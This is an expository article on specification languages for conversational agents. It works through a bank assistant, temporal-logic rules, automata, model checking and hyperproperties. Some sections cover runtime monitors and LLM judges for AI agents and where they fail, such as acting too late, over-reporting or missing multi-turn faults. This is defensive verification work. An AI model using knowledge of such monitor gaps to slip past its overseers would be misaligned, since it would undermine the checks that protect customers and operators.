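# Expressiveness and verifiability in languages for specifying conversational agents

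## What a dialogue specification is and how one can be checked

A dialogue specification is a written description of what a conversational system may, must or must not do. The system may be a telephone menu, a chatbot or an assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Since the 1990s, designers have written these specifications as diagrams, markup, program code and, more recently, instructions in ordinary English. The formats differ in which rules a designer can express and in how much anyone can learn about the system's behaviour before customers use it.

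### Events, traces and state

Take an assistant that answers the telephone for a bank. A caller asks how much money she has. The assistant asks for her date of birth and phone number, and she gives both. A program compares them with the bank's records and reports a match, a database lookup returns a balance of £412.50, and the assistant reads that figure out. The caller then asks for a human being, and the assistant puts her through. Each recorded step of the call is an event, and the ordered sequence of events in one conversation is a trace. In shorthand, the trace of this call is:

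`ask_balance, ask_id, give_id, verify(match), get_balance(412.50), say_balance(412.50), ask_human, transfer`

The caller doesn't hear the identity check or the database lookup, so a transcript of the speech would omit them, but whether the assistant behaved properly depends on both. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing LLM agents, therefore includes calls to outside programs and changes of state in the trace, along with what the two sides say. The meaning of "event" varies. W3C's *Voice eXtensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) version 1.0* (2000), which defines a markup language for telephone dialogues, reserves the word for departures from the normal course, such as a caller staying silent or asking for help.

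State is everything the system stores that can affect what it does next. When a caller asks for their balance, the bank's assistant should ask for identification before `verify(match)` and give the balance afterwards, even if the caller's words are identical, because the state has changed. A telephone menu may store little more than the caller's current place in it, but an LLM assistant usually stores far more. In the simulated bank that Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built to test such assistants in *τ-Knowledge*, the state is the whole bank database and the full record of the conversation so far.

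### Six rules for the bank assistant

Suppose the bank wants its assistant to obey these rules:

- R1. The assistant never gives the balance before it has verified the caller.
- R2. It asks the same question at most three times in a row.
- R3. It eventually follows every request for a human with a transfer.
- R4. The balance it speaks equals the one the database last returned.
- R5. It never gives investment advice.
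- R6. It treats two callers who differ only in name alike.

A checker needs different things for each of R1 to R6. R1 concerns the order of two events, and R2 needs a counter. R3 sets no deadline, so a caller who has asked for a human and is still waiting cannot yet show that the assistant has broken it. R4 compares two sums of money. Applying R5 requires deciding what counts as advice. A breach of R6 is a difference between two calls, so no single call can break it.

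The English policy that Shi and colleagues wrote for their simulated bank comes close to some of these. Before the agent opens a customer's records, the customer must correctly give two out of four items (date of birth, email, phone number, address). A full name is not enough, and the agent must not "leak any information about the user before they are verified". The policy is more definite than R3 about transfers. The agent should try to solve the problem itself if it can, and it may hand the customer over after the fourth request for a human. A checker can look for a fourth request, whereas "eventually" gives it nothing specific to look for. But the policy uses "may" where R3 imposes an obligation, so an agent that ignored a fifth and a sixth request would still comply.

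### Flow languages and rule languages

A designer can enforce R1 by arranging the call so that the system asks for identification, checks it, and only then reads out the balance. Languages for writing down such steps are called flow languages. VoiceXML is one, and W3C describes a VoiceXML application as a "conversational finite state machine" in which the user is always in exactly one state. Colang, a scripting language for LLM applications, is a recent one. In a flow, R1 holds because of how the steps are arranged and need not be stated anywhere, so a colleague who later adds a shortcut from the greeting to the balance breaks R1 without editing any line that mentions it.

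In a rule language, the designer specifies which traces or actions are acceptable, but not how to produce them. The classic example is temporal logic, a formal notation for rules about the order of events. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) uses the pattern "not p until init" for the requirement that nothing of kind p may happen before initialisation. With `say_balance` as p and `verify(match)` as init, the pattern forbids what R1 forbids. The rule fits on one line and still applies if the steps are rearranged, but it isn't enough to produce a conversation, because an assistant that verified every caller and then said nothing more would satisfy it.

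This separation is useful with current systems. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) takes obligations from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and states them separately from the agent, as conditions on its stream of events. It argues that compliance is a property of the whole stream, so a filter that inspects one message at a time, with no memory, cannot express it. Under R1, for example, the sentence "your balance is £412.50" is harmless or a breach depending on what came before.

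English instructions to an LLM fit neither category well because they usually mix steps with prohibitions and have no fixed meaning that a program could work out in advance.

### Four ways of checking, and what a pass is worth

A static check examines the specification before any conversation takes place. The simplest is a syntax check, which confirms that the file will load. A more thorough check looks for steps that no path reaches and jumps to steps that do not exist. The most thorough is model checking, in which a program searches all reachable states of a model of the system for a violation of a rule. In the method that Leucker and Schallhart describe, the checker turns the rule into an automaton, a simple abstract machine, that accepts exactly the runs that break the rule. It then looks for a run that both the automaton and the model allow. If there is none, R1 holds in every call the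 model permits.

That is a very strong guarantee, but it applies only to the model, and the real system may behave somewhat differently. The search can also become unmanageably large. Suppose the assistant has only one question to ask and remembers whether it has verified the caller (two possibilities), how many times in a row it has just asked its question (four, from zero to three) and whether a request for a human is outstanding (two). That makes 16 combinations. If it also remembers a balance below a million pounds, to the penny, there are 1.6 billion. A designer can often shrink the model again, for instance by recording only whether the spoken figure matches the returned one, but someone then has to check that the simplification is faithful.

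A test runs the real system on chosen inputs. A pass shows that the system behaved acceptably on those inputs on that occasion. Mishra and colleagues point out that variations in users' phrasing, database contents, available tools and dialogue turns combine to produce far more conversations than any scripted suite can cover.

A pass also covers only what the test inspects. The simulated bank of Shi and colleagues is now part of Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, a public benchmark that scores customer-service agents on whether they made the correct changes to the database. In early December 2026 the best score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test, was 51.3%. The test is a demanding measure of whether the agent completed the task but a poor test of R1, because an agent that disclosed the balance before verifying the caller, and then did everything else right, would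 probably leave the database in the same state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a sample refund test that requires a call to an identity-checking tool. This is closer to R1 but still weaker, because it requires only that the call occur at some point, while R1 concerns the order of events.

A monitor is a program that reads a conversation as it happens and reports or blocks violations of a rule. Leucker and Schallhart argue that it needs three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. It should return "false" only when every possible continuation would violate the rule, and "true" only when every possible continuation would satisfy it. In the sample call, the verdict on R1 is inconclusive until `verify(match)` and true from then on. If the balance had come first, the verdict would have been false from then on. R2 stays inconclusive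 until a fourth repetition makes it false. R3 stays inconclusive for as long as the conversation can continue, because a missing transfer may still happen and a caller who has been transferred may ask again. So if a monitor reports no violation, we know only that this call doesn't contain one yet. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando 2026), a formal treatment of monitors for LLM agents, also distinguishes a trace with no violation so far from one that satisfies the rule.

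What a monitor can check depends on which events reach it. Ferrando proves that no monitor can judge two traces correctly if they look identical to it but the rule requires different answers for them. If the bank removes amounts of money from its logs for privacy, R4 cannot be checked from those logs. The source of an event also matters. An LLM assistant telling a caller "thank you, you are verified" is not evidence of verification, so a monitor for R1 has to wait for the result of the checking program.

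Blocking a violation is harder than reporting it. According to Ferrando, a monitor prevents violations only if every action passes through a point where the monitor can hold it back, decisions and actions happen one at a time, the monitor rejects every unsafe action, and a rejection or a breakdown of the monitor stops the action. Existing software does not always have a point where a monitor can hold actions back. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) attached monitors to chatbots made with two widely used toolkits. In the version for one of them, Rasa, the monitor could step in only just after the wrong action had taken place, which is too late if the action was speaking a balance aloud.

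Rules that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as R5, require judgement. A person or another LLM reads the conversation and decides whether it follows the rule. A pass means that this judge, with these instructions, found no violation, and how much it can be trusted depends on how often the judge errs. The measurements so far are mixed. In the flight-booking test of Mishra and colleagues, fixed conditions sufficed for 16 of 20 policies, and the other four needed a judge. On those four, the LLM judge reported violations in 77% of cases and human reviewers in 20%. The two human reviewers disagreed only once in 208 decisions, so the problem was the LLM judge and not unclear policies.

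*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports the opposite error in the automatic quality gate for an agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate caught two of nine recurring problems that human readers had identified, and none of 23 defects in another batch. It most often missed faults that spanned several turns. Over 220 conversations, the judging model wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or shopping carts, but its score sheet had no heading for such faults, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". Nobody had connected the scores to the gate either. The failure lay more in the system's design than in the model's ability to detect faults, and a better score sheet would presumably catch some of what was missed.

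LLM judges can also do well. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on the design of software specifications, a single LLM judgement agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). This may be partly because the judges worked through itemised criteria. A bank that wants a model to monitor compliance with R5 would have to test that model on R5, because good performance on other rules is weak evidence of how well it would do on this one.

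### What changes with a language model

In the older kind of chatbot, as Gatti and colleagues describe it, machine learning sorts the user's words into categories such as "asks for balance", and the developer designs the answers. The script therefore defines what the system does, and checking it checks most of the system. An LLM generates its own answers. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, the software samples one, and the process repeats until the utterance is complete. The probabilities come from billions of numbers fixed in training, which nobody can read as a list of steps. A script can still give the model instructions, filter its output or refuse its database requests, but it no longer defines the behaviour, and a static check of the script does not cover the model. Tests are also less conclusive, since the same words from the same caller may produce a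 different reply the next time. By Anthropic's calculation, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

The expressive power of a specification language is the set of behaviours or rules that a designer can state in it, at whatever length. These systems sharpen an old question about whether more expressive power always leaves less that anyone can check in advance. One reason to think so is that a program can search a small menu exhaustively, whereas for a language with unrestricted loops and variables, some questions have no general procedure that answers them for every script. Two of the bank's rules complicate this picture. No formula can express R5, but in a menu with forty recorded prompts, a bank employee can check it before launch by reading all forty. For R1, even an LLM that can say anything has no true balance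 to leak if the database releases a balance only after the checking program has reported a match, though the model might still invent one. This release mechanism has only a handful of states, so it can be checked completely.

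## Kinds of behavioural rule and what it costs to check them

Whether a bank can check a rule before launch depends on the form of the rule and on the system that must follow it. Most of the theory comes from work on concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. The theory also applies to telephone calls with little change because it concerns only sequences.

### Safety and liveness

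Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a rule as the set of sequences that obey it. If a run ends, they repeat its last state forever. A safety rule is one where every sequence that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Write P for the rule, σ for an infinite sequence and σᵢ for its first i states:

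*If σ is not in P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P, whatever infinite sequence β follows.*

R1 (no balance before verification) fits this definition. Once the assistant has read the balance to an unverified caller, nothing later in the call can undo the violation. R2 fits too, because a fourth repetition of a question cannot be undone either.

A rule P is a liveness rule if every finite sequence α can be extended to satisfy it, meaning that there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P. R3 is a liveness rule because a transfer could still follow however long a caller has waited for a human.

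"Safety" is a technical term here, unrelated to harm. "The assistant never says 'um'" is a safety rule, but R3 is not, even though it may matter a great deal to someone reporting a stolen card.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. "The assistant verifies the caller, and doesn't give the balance until it has" combines R1 with a requirement that verification eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider prove that every rule about single runs is the intersection of a safety rule and a liveness rule. Separating the two parts is useful because they need different proofs. To prove R1, an engineer looks for a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, such as "if the assistant has spoken the balance, the caller is verified". To prove R3, she looks for a quantity that keeps shrinking until the transfer happens, such as the number of callers ahead in the queue.

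### R1 and R3 in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "implies" (→). Each is true or false at a given point in a trace:

- `X p` ("next"): p holds at the next event.
- `p U q` ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that.
- `F p` ("eventually"): p holds now or later.
- `G p` ("always"): p holds now and at every later event.
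- `p W q` ("weak until"): p holds until q does, or p holds forever.

Next and until are enough to define the others, as Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, shows. `F p` is short for `true U p`, `G p` for `¬F ¬p`, and `p W q` for "`p U q` or `G p`". With these operators, R1 and R3 each take one line:

`R1: ¬say_balance W verify(match)`

`R3: G (ask_human → F transfer)`

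R1 needs the weak form of until. With `U`, the formula would also require a verification to take place, so the assistant would break the rule if a caller only wanted the branch's opening hours.

*Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali) lists both formulas among the standard patterns for describing business processes, under the names "precedence" and "response". It also lists a stricter pattern, "alternate precedence", which would require a fresh verification before each reading of the balance. It is unclear from the English wording of R1 whether the bank wants precedence or alternate precedence, so whoever writes the formula has to ask.

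R2 uses the "next" operator, X. Suppose the trace contains only the assistant's questions, and let q be one of them. Then `G ¬(q ∧ X q ∧ X X q ∧ X X X q)` forbids asking q four times in a row (∧ means "and"), and the bank writes one such formula per question. R5 becomes `G ¬advice`. This formula doesn't define advice, so it works only if something else has already labelled the right utterances `advice`.

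Such formulas are easy to get wrong. De Giacomo and Vardi define "until" correctly in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, but swap its two halves when they explain it in English. LLMs cannot yet reliably replace a careful human author. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures are only a rough guide to how a model would do on R1, because a planning language is not temporal logic.

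### How R3 reads when the call ends

LTL was designed for systems that run forever, but telephone calls end. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore interpret the same formulas over finite traces, where `F transfer` means that a transfer occurs before the trace ends. R3 then means "always, if the caller asks for a human, a transfer follows later in this call". When the call ends, the open verdict becomes yes or no. In the sample call the last event is a transfer, so R3 holds. Without that event, the assistant would have broken R3.

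De Giacomo and colleagues describe software that uses this reading to steer a process while it runs. A rule is "pending" if the trace so far does not satisfy it, and the process may end only when no rule is pending. The bank's assistant would therefore not be allowed to hang up on someone who is still waiting for a human.

The assistant can't stop the caller from hanging up, though. If she gives up after ten seconds, the trace breaks R3 through no fault of the assistant. The bank could excuse such calls by changing the end of the formula to "eventually a transfer or the caller hangs up", but then an assistant that simply waited for people to give up would comply. A deadline is better, such as a transfer within the assistant's next three turns. It also turns R3 into a safety rule, because a missed deadline is a violation that nothing later can repair.

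Other rules change meaning more drastically. A conversation that never ends can satisfy "Every question is followed by an answer, and every answer by another question", but a finished call that contains a question cannot, because the rule would require another question or answer after the last one. De Giacomo and colleagues tested 18 standard patterns for this sort of shift and found it in one. That pattern's formula is meant to keep two tasks from happening next to each other, but on a finite trace it also forbids the first task from coming last. Earlier descriptions of the pattern had not mentioned this.

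### An automaton for R1

A program can translate any LTL formula into a finite automaton. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, defines one as a finite set of states, some of them starting states and some of them accepting, with a function that gives the possible next states for each state and input symbol. The automaton accepts a finite trace if reading it can end in an accepting state. R1 needs three states:

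| State | after `verify(match)` | after `say_balance` | after any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (start, accepting) | Verified | Violated | Unverified |
| Verified (accepting) | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Violated (not accepting) | Violated | Violated | Violated |

On the sample call, the automaton stays in Unverified through `ask_balance`, `ask_id` and `give_id`. It moves to Verified on `verify(match)`, stays there for the remaining four events, and accepts. Now take a call in which the assistant does things in the wrong order:

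`ask_balance, get_balance(412.50), say_balance(412.50), ask_id, give_id, verify(match)`

The first two events leave the automaton in Unverified, and the third takes it to Violated. The late verification has no effect because no transition leads out of Violated.

The automaton for R3 has two states, "no request outstanding", which is accepting, and "request outstanding". A request for a human moves it from the first to the second, and a transfer moves it back. It has no trap state like Violated, so it can always recover, which is why R3 is a liveness rule. An infinite trace has no last state, so the test is whether the automaton passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

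### Rules that compare values

R4 requires the spoken balance to equal the one that the database last returned. LTL has no variables for sums of money, only a finite list of propositions that are true or false at each event. The bank could define one proposition for each possible amount, but covering every amount below a million pounds, to the penny, would take 100 million propositions. It could instead have a small program compare the two figures and record an event `wrong_balance` if they differ. R4 then becomes `G ¬wrong_balance`, an ordinary safety rule, but the bank has to trust the program.

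Some rule languages handle values directly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Agent-C, which translates its rules into first-order logic, a logic with variables and quantifiers. In one example, a shop assistant must not fetch an order's details until it has looked up the customer by email. The rule also requires that the lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that the customer found owns the order.

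Our formula for R1 does not capture the condition about the owner. The event `verify(match)` records that the assistant has verified somebody, but not whom, so an assistant that verified Anna and then read out Ben's balance would satisfy the formula. R1 has to compare the verified customer with the owner of the account, which makes it a rule about values as well as order. Another of Agent-C's rules requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. If the trace does not contain the original payment method, the checker has to query the shop's records.

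### Rules about other possible calls

A bank might also promise that a caller can always reach a human. This differs from R3, which applies only once somebody has asked. The bank keeps this promise if its menu offers "press 0 for a person" at every point, even if nobody ever presses 0. LTL cannot express the promise because, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, linear-time logics describe the runs that actually happen and cannot state that an action is possible.

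Computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic, can express that an option always remains open. It puts `E` ("on some path") or `A` ("on all paths") in front of each temporal operator. The formula `AG EF transfer` means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to a transfer. R3 requires that a transfer inevitably follow a request for a human, which in CTL would be `AG (ask_human → AF transfer)`. No number of transcripts can establish `AG EF transfer`, because a transcript omits the options that the caller did not take. To check it, someone has to inspect the system or a model of it.

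R6 requires equal treatment of callers who differ only in name, so checking it involves comparing calls. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such rules hyperproperties. An ordinary rule is a set of acceptable traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all the traces it can produce. One of their examples is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, where whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others were. Another is noninterference, a security policy under which the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance can observe. R6 resembles noninterference, with the caller's name in place of the high-clearance users' commands.

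HyperLTL, the logic that Finkbeiner surveys, extends LTL with variables for whole traces. Treat each exchange, a caller's turn and the assistant's response, as one step. Let `input` stand for everything the assistant receives apart from the name, and `reply` for everything it does apart from speaking the name. A strict version of R6, adapted from a formula of Finkbeiner's, is then:

`∀π ∀π′: (reply_π ↔ reply_π′) W ¬(input_π ↔ input_π′)`

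In words, for any two possible calls π and π′, the replies stay the same at least until the inputs differ.

This is too strict for an LLM, whose wording can vary between identical calls. Generalized noninterference, which security researchers developed for systems that behave unpredictably, suggests a looser R6. For any two possible calls, there must be a third possible call that combines the name from one with the inputs and replies from the other. But this version is very weak, because an assistant that turned down 40% of requests under one name and 1% under another would pass, since both outcomes are possible under both names. A rule that captured what most people mean by equal treatment would have to mention probabilities.

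Restricting a system can also make it violate the looser version. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the policy because its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. If a programmer narrows the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, the policy fails, although the original system permitted every run of the new one. This cannot happen with R1, because if no call that an assistant can produce breaks the rule, removing some of those calls cannot create a violation. A bank that restricts what its assistant may say therefore has to check the looser R6 again, even if the restriction looks harmless.

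The six rules differ in how much someone must see to prove a breach:

| Rule | Kind | Smallest proof of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Safety; compares values if it must identify the account | One call, up to the moment the assistant speaks the balance |
| R2 | Safety, with a count up to a fixed limit | One call, up to the fourth repetition |
| R3 | Liveness | One finished call |
| R4 | Safety, comparing values | One call, up to the wrong figure, with the database's answer |
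| R5 | Safety, once utterances carry labels | One call, up to the advice, and a judgement that it is advice |
| R6 (strict) | Hyperproperty | Two calls |

### What checking costs

Systems with finitely many states take the least computation to check. The model checker searches through pairs of a model state and a state of the rule's automaton. The time grows in proportion to the size of the model and, at worst, exponentially with the length of the formula. R1 is short and its automaton has three states, so for the 16-state assistant of the previous section, the checker visits at most 48 pairs.

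The exponential factor is seldom a problem for rules like R1 to R3, because people write short rules. Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that the worst case also depends on which operators a rule uses, and *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (2007) refines that result. In practice, the size of the model is usually the problem. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of states, but every additional yes-or-no variable doubles that number, and a remembered balance multiplies it far more. The section on dialogue graphs discusses how large real dialogue systems are.

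A program can also check a finite model against R6. For the strict version, it can run two copies of the model side by side, which gives 256 combinations of states for a 16-state model. The looser version, which tolerates an LLM's varying wording, guarantees less and is also harder to check, because it mixes "for all" with "there exists". According to Finkbeiner, each switch between the two makes the check exponentially harder.

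A finite set of states is no longer enough if conversations can nest without limit. Suppose the assistant asks for a date of birth, the caller asks why the bank needs it, and halfway through the explanation she asks what data protection law is. The assistant has to return to the interrupted questions in reverse order, so it keeps them in a stack, a list in which it can add or remove items only at the top. If the stack can grow without limit, there are infinitely many possible states, and standard finite-state methods no longer work, as Alur, Bouajjani and Esparza note for programs with recursive procedures.

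LTL rules remain decidable for such systems, meaning that some procedure always terminates with the right answer. *Efficient Algorithms for Model Checking Pushdown Systems* (Esparza, Hansel and colleagues) gives an algorithm whose running time grows at most with the cube of the system's size, so doubling the system multiplies the bound by eight. LTL cannot express the rule that every digression returns to the question it interrupted, because matching each departure with its return takes unlimited memory. *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns* (Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan) introduces CaRet, a logic designed for such rules, and a program can still check its formulas. A designer can avoid these methods by capping the nesting at, say, five levels, which makes the system finite again.

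General-purpose code cannot always be checked automatically. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, any question about what the program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that even a machine with a finite program and two unlimited counters, which it can raise, lower and test for zero, can carry out any computation.

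R1 illustrates why. Suppose a dialogue script greets the caller, runs some program Q, and, if Q finishes, reads out the balance without verifying the caller. This script breaks R1 if and only if Q finishes. A checker that gave the correct answer on R1 for every script could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Real computers have finite memory, so every real system has finitely many states, but there can still be too many for any computer to check one by one. Two 64-bit counters, for example, have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations of values.

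### Does more expressive power leave less to check?

The usual argument for a tradeoff rests on these results. A richer flow language can describe everything a poorer one can, and more. With unrestricted loops and variables, it can describe systems that carry out arbitrary computations, and no procedure can check even R1 for all of them. A designer who chooses the richer language therefore gives up the ability to check the system in advance.

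The argument is right up to its last step, which doesn't follow because the impossibility result is about all scripts in the language and the bank has only one script to check. If that script contains only one command that speaks the balance, and the command sits directly inside a test for successful verification, a simple program can confirm R1 however rich the language is. The designer does lose the assurance, before writing anything, that a checker will be able to give an answer, but this loss is much smaller than the one claimed in the argument.

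When an exact check isn't possible, a standard method is to examine a set of traces that includes every trace the script can produce and some that it can't. If none of these traces breaks the rule, no real call does, but a trace that breaks it may be a false alarm. For example, a script might set a variable `v` to true after a successful verification and later read out the balance only if `v` is true. A checker that ignores `v` treats both outcomes of the test as possible, so it reports that an unverified caller can hear the balance. Keeping track of `v` removes this false alarm. Pommellet and Touili (2020) use this kind of approximation in *LTL Model Checking for Communicating Concurrent Programs*, for programs in which even the reachability of states is undecidable.

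The same method can be taken to an extreme with the database described at the end of the previous section, which releases a balance only after a match. The checker can assume that the LLM may request anything in any order and still show that no true balance is released before a match. This works because the rule concerns something the LLM does not control. If the checker assumes that the LLM may say anything, it will always report a possible violation of a rule about the LLM's own words, such as R5.

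Another weakness of the argument is that people use "expressive" both for what a language can state and for how briefly it can state it. Brevity alone can increase the computation required. Vardi gives the example of recognising traces in which the nth symbol from the end is an *a*. An automaton that may guess needs n + 1 states, while one that may not needs 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is 21 states against 1,048,576, though both accept the same traces. Brevity can also reduce computation. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) examines formulas that refer only to earlier events, such as "whenever the assistant speaks the balance, a match has already occurred". These formulas can express the same rules as ordinary LTL on finite traces, but translating them into automata takes exponentially less computation.

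A rule language can sometimes be made more expressive without making its rules much harder to check. LTL cannot express the rule that every second event must be a notice that the bank is recording the call, whatever comes in between. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a logic that can express this and every other rule that a finite automaton can recognise, and checking it falls in the same complexity class as checking LTL. *Extended Computation Tree Logic* adds to CTL the ability to match nested pairs, and a finite model can still be checked in polynomial time.

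The usual argument applies to flow languages, and it is a mistake to extend it to rule languages. A finite menu can be checked even against a rule as elaborate as R6, whereas no general method can check unrestricted code even against R1. If a bank has to limit expressive power somewhere, these results favour simplifying the flow language rather than the rule language.

Rich rule languages make it harder to check whether the rules are consistent, even before there is a system to test. With LTL rules, a program can determine whether any call could satisfy all of them together. It can also find actions that the rules have made impossible, which De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali call dead tasks. If a privacy officer added a rule that the assistant must never verify anyone, this check would show that, given R1, the assistant could never read out a balance again. Finkbeiner reports that no general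 procedure can decide whether HyperLTL rules are consistent when they put "for all" before "there exists", as the looser R6 does. A bank might therefore be able to test any particular menu against its fairness rules but have no sure way of finding out whether any system could satisfy them.

The argument also assumes that the system being checked is the one that users will talk to. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, observes that engineers usually have to rewrite an agent in the model checker's language, at least partly by hand, with no guarantee that the new version is faithful. Even a faithful version may go out of date if the agent keeps learning. A designer who describes a complicated assistant in a simple language gets a model that is easy to check, but the check does not cover the complexity that the model leaves out.

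## Finite-state dialogue graphs

The simplest flow language is a diagram called a finite-state dialogue graph. Each node is something the system says, usually a question, and each edge is an answer it can recognise, leading to the next node. Many telephone systems of the 1990s worked this way. In *Building 10,000 spoken dialogue systems*, Sutton, Novick and colleagues (1996) presented the CSLU toolkit, named after the Center for Spoken Language Understanding in Oregon. They hoped that a cheap and easy tool would bring thousands of such systems into use. Designers drew the graph on screen by linking ready-made dialogue objects.

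*Modelling spoken dialogues with state transition diagrams* (McTear, 1998) reports on several projects that used the CSLU toolkit. McTear points out that the graph's edges fix every path in advance, and so determine every legal dialogue. The graph is therefore both the program and a complete description of the conversations it allows, which makes it unusually easy to check.

### The bank assistant as a graph

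A small version of the bank's assistant needs seven nodes:

| Node | What the assistant does | Where the call goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Asks how it can help | "balance" → Identify; "opening hours" → Hours; "a person" → Transfer |
| Identify | Asks for date of birth and phone number | match → Balance; no match → Transfer; "a person" → Transfer |
| Balance | Reads out the balance | → More |
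| Hours | Reads out the opening hours | → More |
| More | Asks "Anything else?" | "balance" → Identify; "opening hours" → Hours; "a person" → Transfer; "no" → End |
| Transfer | Puts the caller through | the assistant's part is over |
| End | Says goodbye | the call is over |

To check R1 (no balance before verification), a program searches pairs that each combine a node with a state of R1's automaton, starting from (Greeting, Unverified).

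1. From Greeting the caller can go to Identify, Hours or Transfer. None of these moves involves a verification or a balance, so the automaton stays in Unverified.
2. From (Identify, Unverified), a match leads to (Balance, Verified). Anything else leads to (Transfer, Unverified).
3. From (Balance, Verified), the assistant reads out the balance, which the automaton permits, and the call moves to (More, Verified).
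4. From (Hours, Unverified), the call moves to (More, Unverified), and from there to Identify, Hours, Transfer or End, all still Unverified.
5. From (More, Verified), the call can reach the same four nodes, now Verified. Following their edges produces no new pairs.

The search ends after finding 12 of the 21 possible pairs. None of the 12 contains Violated, so R1 holds in every call the graph allows, however many times the caller moves between Hours and More.

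Now suppose callers complain about having to identify themselves twice in one call, and a designer redirects the answer "balance" at More straight to Balance. A tester who asks for the balance twice will find that the change works. The search, however, now gets from (More, Unverified) to (Balance, Unverified), and the next event takes the automaton to Violated. The program can print the call that led there:

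`ask_hours, say_hours, ask_balance, say_balance`

A caller who asks about opening hours first can hear a balance without being verified. To fix this, the designer has to draw the Hours and More states twice, once for verified callers and once for everyone else, because a plain graph stores only the caller's current state.

### Dead ends and exits

Similar searches can check other properties of the graph. Following the edges forward from Greeting finds every node that a call can reach, and callers will never hear the prompts at any other node. Nodes without outgoing edges are dead ends, which here should be only Transfer and End. Following the edges backward from Transfer finds every node from which the caller can still reach a person. In this graph that is every node except End, so the bank can promise that callers can reach a person at any point before the call ends.

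Researchers asked the same questions about screens and buttons. Campos and Harrison (1997), in *Formally Verifying Interactive Systems*, review a method by Abowd, Wang and Monk, who translated tables of user actions into the input language of SMV, a model checker for CTL. Designers can use their templates to check whether an action can ever become available, whether the dialogue can get stuck, and whether the user can complete a task from the start. SMV requires every state to have a successor, so it cannot represent a stuck dialogue directly. The method therefore adds an artificial event called "stuck", which happens when no other event can.

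Another method in the same review, by Paternó, loses more because its translation into a finite machine drops the conditions on actions. An OK button that should work only after the user has filled in every field becomes available at all times. The machine therefore allows more than the real system does. For R1 this can at worst cause a false alarm, but it is more dangerous for the promise that callers can reach a person. If the bank transfers calls only from nine to five and the translation drops that condition, the checker will report that callers can always reach a person, even outside those hours.

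All these results also concern the speech recogniser's output, which may differ from what the caller said. If the caller says "a person" and the recogniser outputs "balance", the assistant follows the wrong edge, and nothing in the graph shows the error.

### The cost of flexible conversation

Because recognisers make mistakes, designers in the 1990s often had the system confirm what it had heard, so the graph also had to represent which items were confirmed. Suppose the bank's assistant also sets up regular payments, for which it needs five items: the payee, amount, start date, frequency and source account. Each item can be empty, filled or confirmed, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. If the assistant also counts retries of each item from 0 to 3, each has 3 × 4 = 12 conditions, and the total is 12⁵ = 248,832 combinations.

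A designer can avoid most of these combinations by fixing the order of the questions. If the assistant confirms each item before asking for the next, and then discards its retry count, only the current item varies. That item is empty or filled, with one of four retry counts, which makes eight conditions. Five items and the finished form therefore need 41 conditions in all. Letting callers give the items in any order adds the other 248,791 combinations.

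Callers give the requested information in any order. In McTear's example, a traveller who is asked for the destination also gives the departure time. A system that follows a fixed graph ignores the time and asks for it later. The designer can add nodes and edges for such answers, but McTear cites an estimate that a graph with this flexibility would need tens of thousands of transitions for a Philips system with about 1,000 questions. Dependencies between items cause similar trouble. In a Danish flight reservation system, a caller could choose a discounted fare, confirm several details, and then learn that the desired flight was not available at that price. Saying "change" corrected only the latest item, so callers had to repeat it to get back to an earlier one.

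Combining the 248,832 states with the automaton for R1 gives at most 746,496 pairs. The checker can easily search that many, but nobody can draw a diagram with 248,832 states or keep it free of mistakes. The limit here comes from the notation, so a shorter notation for the same graph would remove it.

Rigid dialogues could also work as well as flexible ones. McTear describes a comparison of two versions of a call assistance service, one that led the caller through fixed steps and one that accepted the whole request in a single sentence. The flexible version needed fewer turns at best, but it made more recognition errors, and correcting them offset the savings. The fixed version was no slower overall, and users were satisfied with both. With recognisers as poor as those of the 1990s, the restriction that made a dialogue easy to check also made it more reliable, though this advantage shrinks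 as recognition improves.

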